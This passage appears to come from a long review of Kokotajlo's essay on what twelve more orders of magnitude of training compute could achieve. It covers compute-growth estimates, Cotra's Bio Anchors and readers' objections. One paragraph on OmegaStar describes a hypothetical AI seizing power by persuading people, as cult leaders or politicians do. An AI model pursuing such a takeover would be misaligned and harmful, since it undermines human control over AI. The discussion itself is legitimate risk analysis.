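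The argument has much less force for anyone who starts below 80% on 12 or fewer extra orders of magnitude of compute being enough. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on the risk of power-seeking AI, put 65% on 12 or fewer and 25% on six or fewer. He was forecasting AI that has advanced skills, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, and he gave it a 20% chance by 2030. Kokotajlo accepted that these numbers avoid the steepness problem. He said that, for making decisions, 20% was "not much different" from his own 50%. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter.

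Kokotajlo later used Carlsmith's figures to estimate a date. He guessed that the 50% mark was at about ten more orders of magnitude, as a straight line between Carlsmith's two figures would suggest. He entered the resulting 3 × 10^33 FLOP into an online model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains the model, in which AI improves continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. The result was a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. That is much earlier than Cotra's median, even though the compute requirement is only about 1.5 orders of magnitude lower than hers. Much of the difference therefore comes from Davidson's assumptions about growth, including that AI speeds up AI research.

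### How fast does compute grow?

Demski had already seen that the dates depend on how fast training compute grows. Demski pointed out that if the very fast trend from the 2010s had continued, 12 orders of magnitude would have been about 12 years away instead of 75, and worrying about 2030 would make sense. Demski couldn't see how Kokotajlo's conclusion could be the same in both cases.

Kokotajlo answered that neither he nor Cotra was extending the fast trend. They assumed something like the historical pace of two orders of magnitude a decade, plus higher spending as TAI came closer. Cotra thought spending would take decades to reach a trillion dollars, while Kokotajlo thought it might happen by 2030. He thought even an increase equivalent to eight more orders of magnitude was likely by then. The historical pace supplies only two of the eight, so he was relying on spending and algorithms for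 the rest.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP six years earlier, so the increase for those models is at most about 2.5 orders of magnitude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning after the initial training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

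Better algorithms added more than larger training runs did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many AI benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient each year. Over six years, that would be 4.7 orders of magnitude.

| Source of the increase, 2020 to 2026 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
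| Training compute, from GPT-3 to 10^26 FLOP | up to 2.5 |
| Algorithms, at sixfold a year | 4.7 |
| Total | about 7 |

The split agrees with *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 overview that attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. But the total is sensitive to the yearly rate. At threefold a year, it would be 5.4. The rate may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

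On these estimates, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by roughly six orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo had expected that much growth by 2030, so his confidence was justified, and his forecast was if anything too cautious.

The total is weaker evidence of how much compute TAI requires. It rests on the assumption that 2020 methods would have matched today's models with ten million times more compute, and nobody can run that experiment. Some newer methods may do things that a larger GPT-3 never would. The total also leaves out the compute models use while answering. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes the recent acceleration to this "test-time compute" and estimates that GPT-5 was at most about one order of magnitude larger than GPT-4.

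The total also does not settle Question Two, which is about +12 OOMs. AI had not changed the world as much as the industrial revolution by December 2026, but this is only weak evidence against the very lowest compute requirements, because a model's effects come after its training and a transformative model could already exist.

### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked back at Bio Anchors in February 2026 and found that most of it had held up. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of its forecasts with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she didn't account for companies training their models for longer, and she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, these led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually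 grew 10.7-fold.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the compute a program needed to match AlexNet, an influential early system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI, since researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model has done yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even the study's rate was well below the threefold a year that Crox reports.

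When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030. A rougher calculation for Cotra's model gives a similar date. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains about one order of magnitude annually and reaches +12 around 2032, rather than around 2050 as Cotra expected. Someone who had answered 50% to Question Two, and so had no reason to update on Kokotajlo's essay, would now have a median in the early 2030s.

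This makes the essay's crux look less important. Moving from 50% to 80% on Question Two brought the median forward by about ten years, while correcting the growth rate brings it forward by nearly 20. Kokotajlo expected algorithms to improve only "a bit" faster than Cotra assumed.

Alexander also passed on a criticism of the distribution itself in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter, noticed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If that is right, Cotra's median of 10^35 isn't firmly based on the methods of 2020. Question Two doesn't have this weakness,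 since readers answer it by judging those methods directly.

### Kokotajlo's current forecast

Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, a research group, and still uses effective compute in his forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's model, which estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding at a leading company. The model bases this estimate on measurements of existing systems, such as the length of the tasks they can complete and how much they speed up programmers.

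Kokotajlo's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

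The latest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all think that milestone will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The milestone is narrower than TAI, since a company could automate its own research some time before the rest of the economy changes.

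## How did other readers judge the post?

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* included a poll asking readers for their inside view on Question Two. Kokotajlo had expected some answers of 10% or 20% and a larger group around 50%, but he wrote in the comments that "everyone agrees with me!"

The poll is weak evidence that the scenarios are convincing. Readers chose whether to answer, and someone who found the exercise silly had little reason to enter a number. The question also encouraged high answers, since it left out the allowance for error that had lowered Kokotajlo's own answer. He later talked to various people and found at least a few who put the chance below 80%. He then listed some ways 12 more orders of magnitude of compute might not be enough.

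The list began with a break in the scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data and compute and its performance. GPT's performance had followed a steady trend over about five orders of magnitude (OOMs), but that doesn't guarantee another five. LSTMs, an older kind of network often used for text, had arguably levelled off already. Kokotajlo thought the important question for timelines was whether the trend would break by +6 OOMs, and he put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. If it did, Amp(GPT-7) had about an 80% chance of failing, and OmegaStar would probably fail too. Amp therefore has about a 16% chance of failing from this cause alone. The five projects are also less independent than they look, because a break in the trend could make two of them fail.

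Another person Kokotajlo asked gave 70%, close to Carlsmith's 65%, and was mainly unsure whether researchers could adapt to such large compute budgets quickly enough. This doubt is partly about the deadline in Question Two. If researchers needed ten years to learn to use the extra compute, they would miss the deadline even if 10^35 FLOP were enough to train TAI.

Some readers thought of further uses for the compute. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wanted people to consider meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn, and automated searches for better network designs, as well as bigger networks. He expected meta-learned algorithms to overtake hand-made ones eventually, as learned features had overtaken hand-made features. Kokotajlo was keen to add this to the list. It supports a high answer to Question Two, though it would use compute to discover the kind of new ideas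 that the thought experiment otherwise leaves out.

### Objections to particular projects

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked why nobody had made Neuromorph work on a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Shah took the essay's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron and calculated the cost of running 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a simulated day each:

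302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

That would have cost about $3 in 2021.

Kokotajlo replied that a worm is harder to simulate per neuron than a human. Every worm has the same 302 neurons with the same connections, so its genes can specify each one in detail. The human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah wasn't much swayed, and pointed out that even if worms were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference probably wasn't much larger than a factor of 100.

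Kokotajlo's better reply was to ask whether anyone had tried the massive search he described. Shah's $3 search would cover 10,000 worm brains, while Neuromorph would test ten billion human ones. Testing ten billion worm brains for a day each would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3, and would cost $3 million at Shah's price. A failed $3 search therefore wouldn't show that the full search would fail. Still, some sign of progress from smaller searches would make Neuromorph more believable. Shah and Kokotajlo considered betting on what the research showed, but Shah didn't think reading it was worth the time, and reading it didn't appeal to Kokotajlo either.

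Shah also thought the project left too much unspecified, such as how the neurons connect and receive input. In his view, a team that guessed these details would get "gibberish eternally", and one that searched through all the options would soon run out of compute. Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", and thought that if the project disappointed, the system would more likely just be no better than an ordinary network of the same size, which at the size of a human brain would still beat GPT-3. A former neuroscientist in the discussion was more optimistic than either, and thought a simplified brain simulation could succeed with far fewer than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute.

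Shah also doubted the other projects. He argued, following Cotra's report, that people don't usually design things much better than evolution does, and that reproducing something as computationally demanding as the brain could take more compute than the fairy provides. This objection is more general than the one about worms, and it explains how someone could read all five scenarios and stay near 50%.

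A reader who worked in aerospace raised a problem for Skunkworks, the engineering project. This reader's simulations were often limited by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes around in zero gravity, and more compute can't supply that data. Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He argued that existing simulations are already accurate enough to be useful and that more compute would make them more accurate, but he didn't know whether they would become useful enough to transform anything.

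The reader thought that poor knowledge of physics might also limit Crystal Nights, the simulated evolution. Kokotajlo answered that the virtual world has to be complex in the right ways but doesn't have to be accurate, and that its designers could even choose physical laws that need little compute and favour intelligence. The reader accepted this, noting that people can play video games whose physical laws differ from the ones they evolved under.

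The most important objection to OmegaStar appeared in the comments on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. A commenter argued that an AI able to take over the world would have to plan over billions of steps, while a typical game takes thousands, and would have to process far more sensory information than StarCraft provides. The commenter thought each of these differences would add a few orders of magnitude to the compute requirement, bringing the total closer to Cotra's estimate.

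Billions of steps are a million times more than thousands. If training compute rose in proportion, the 3 × 10^34 FLOP that OmegaStar uses on games would become 3 × 10^40, far more than the fairy provides. Kokotajlo didn't expect it to rise that much. According to the commenter's summary of their disagreement, which Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed, he thought a system trained on many short games would learn much of what it needs for long plans "for free". He also thought it wouldn't need to control robots, and that taking over would require fewer steps than people assume. He had in mind an AI that gains power as politicians, generals and cult leaders do, by persuading people to do what it wants.

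The commenter judged that Kokotajlo's timelines depended more on the last two points than on the first. Those two points concern what a takeover requires, rather than how much compute would transform the economy. The commenter accepted that the essay made a strong case for "something crazy happening by 2030", unless the scaling laws broke, and a weaker one for a takeover by then. But the objection about long plans also matters for TAI, because many valuable jobs involve projects that last for months. Cotra's long-horizon anchor, with a median of 10^38 FLOP, covers the possibility that such skills need equally long training, whereas Kokotajlo only expresses the hope that skills will transfer.

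### nostalgebraist's review

In LessWrong's review of 2021 posts, the user nostalgebraist praised the essay's question and criticised its answers. Forecasters usually start with an imagined technology and ask how much compute it would require. nostalgebraist argued that they should then ask what else people could build with that much compute. Forecasters who ask only the first question assume that the imagined technology is a sensible use of the compute. There may be an easier way to get the same result, or a way to build something better with the same compute, and both are easier to see when forecasters start from a fixed amount of compute. nostalgebraist called this an important contribution to AI forecasting and credited it with influencing a view of Bio Anchors.

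nostalgebraist found the five projects much less convincing because they "describe inputs, not outcomes". Kokotajlo says how much compute each project would use, but leaves the reader to infer that the results would be amazing. nostalgebraist's clearest example was Skunkworks, where Kokotajlo divides up the compute but barely discusses what anyone would get from it. nostalgebraist thought Kokotajlo could replace that whole section with a single sentence saying that more compute would presumably help engineering simulations.

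Amp(GPT-7) has the same problem. Its evolutionary search takes about as much compute as training the model. nostalgebraist pointed out that researchers could have run a smaller version with GPT-3, using about as much compute as training GPT-3 took. The review gives the number of calls per run as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, but only the larger number fits its description of each run as a simulated day.

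| | Amp(GPT-7) | Version with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^17 | 1.75 × 10^11 |
| Calls per run | 10^8 | 10^5 |
| Length of a run, at a second per call | about three years | about a day |
| Bureaucracies per generation | 50,000 | 1,600 |
| Generations | 50,000 | 1,600 |
| FLOP for the search | 5 × 10^34 | 9 × 10^22 |

The last row counts each call as one token and uses the corrected multiplier of two FLOP per parameter per call. With the essay's original multiplier of six, the smaller search takes 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3.

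If 50,000 generations would produce something transformative, 1,600 should produce at least something, yet nobody had thought the smaller search worth running. nostalgebraist asked what 1,600 generations were "not enough" for, and whether 50,000 would be enough. One possible answer is that GPT-3 made too many mistakes for any arrangement of calls to achieve much, while GPT-7 would be reliable enough for long chains of calls to work. But Kokotajlo would have to argue for that threshold. Without that argument, readers can't tell from the large numbers what the extra compute would achieve.

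Kokotajlo thanked nostalgebraist and agreed that he could have argued much more for the projects. For OmegaStar, he could have reasoned from AlphaStar's "superhuman" play at StarCraft to superhuman play at every game. For Amp, he could have explained how it combines the strengths of language models with those of ordinary software. He left this out mainly because the essay was long and he was short of time. He had hoped that readers would say why a particular design would fail, so that he could debate it with them in the comments.

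Kokotajlo's other reason for being vague was his unease about publishing AI designs, which had also led him to choose +12 OOMs over +6. He could have made much the same point with +6, though not with +3, but he wanted "an extra smidgen of distance" between the essay and a plan for building such a system soon. He thought arguing forcefully that the designs would work would have been worse. This is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't make the vague descriptions more convincing. Kokotajlo said he too would love to read the more careful version that nostalgebraist wanted. He would have preferred an essay explaining why none of the five designs would work, since he would learn something he didn't already think he knew.

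### Stein-Perlman's review and the vote

Kokotajlo thought another reviewer, Zach Stein-Perlman, had understood the essay best. Stein-Perlman called its ideas the "single best way to forecast timelines" then available. He distinguished the growth of compute from the amount transformative AI requires, and so avoided the mistake Shimi and his colleagues had made.

Stein-Perlman still shared some of nostalgebraist's doubts about outcomes. In a separate comment, he asked how OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform the world. After Kokotajlo answered that they would automate much of the economy and speed up AI research, Stein-Perlman said he would "struggle to tell a story" about how OmegaStar could do this. Kokotajlo suggested working out which skills such a system would need, then asking whether its training would reward them, whether the model was large enough to learn them, and whether it would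 train for long enough. He agreed that writing this up would be valuable, but hadn't made it a priority.

In *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Raemon wrote that the opening of nostalgebraist's review had made him feel he understood the essay's main point for the first time, although he had helped Kokotajlo format the essay in 2021. Kokotajlo had told nostalgebraist that reversing the question was a real contribution, but that the crux was still the main contribution.

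The essay finished eighth in the 2021 Review, in which 238 people voted, and received a $600 prize. The review by Shimi, Collman and Perret was also a candidate. One user hadn't had time to examine the review thoroughly, but thought it "seems sad not to include it" when the essay it discussed was a candidate too. Raemon said he would probably award the review a retroactive prize of $400 to $1,000. Until then, the largest prize for a review had been $200.

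### Can a flexible model be informative?

Cotra's spreadsheet had given a median of about 2030 with Kokotajlo's settings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, saw this as a weakness of the model. He argued that if it can produce either 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, it only makes that person's intuition look more rigorous. The objection also applies to Kokotajlo's essay, whose conclusion depends on a probability that readers supply after imagining five projects. Kokotajlo had himself called this approach subjective and "hand-wavy".

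Kokotajlo valued the model because it showed where he and Cotra disagreed. He had begun several documents about their various disagreements, but after working with the spreadsheet for a few months, he concluded that the distribution of training requirements mattered most and set the documents aside. Two people who give only their forecasts, such as 2030 and 2050, can't use them to work out which disagreement matters most.

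The model also does more than return whatever date its user had in mind, because the same belief about +12 OOMs gives a much later date when compute is growing slowly. Kokotajlo made this point in another discussion, about whether the same method would have predicted TAI soon in earlier decades. He argued that nobody before 2010 had the scaling laws that make 80% on Question Two plausible, and that even someone who believed in 80% would have expected compute for AI training to grow slowly, covering only one or two of the 12 orders of magnitude in the near future.

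Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for inputs that nobody can measure. People can compare forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress with what happened, as Alexander did in his retrospective, and correct the ones that were wrong. But nobody can train a model with 10^35 FLOP and the methods of 2020 to see if it would be transformative, so answering Question Two still relies on judgement.
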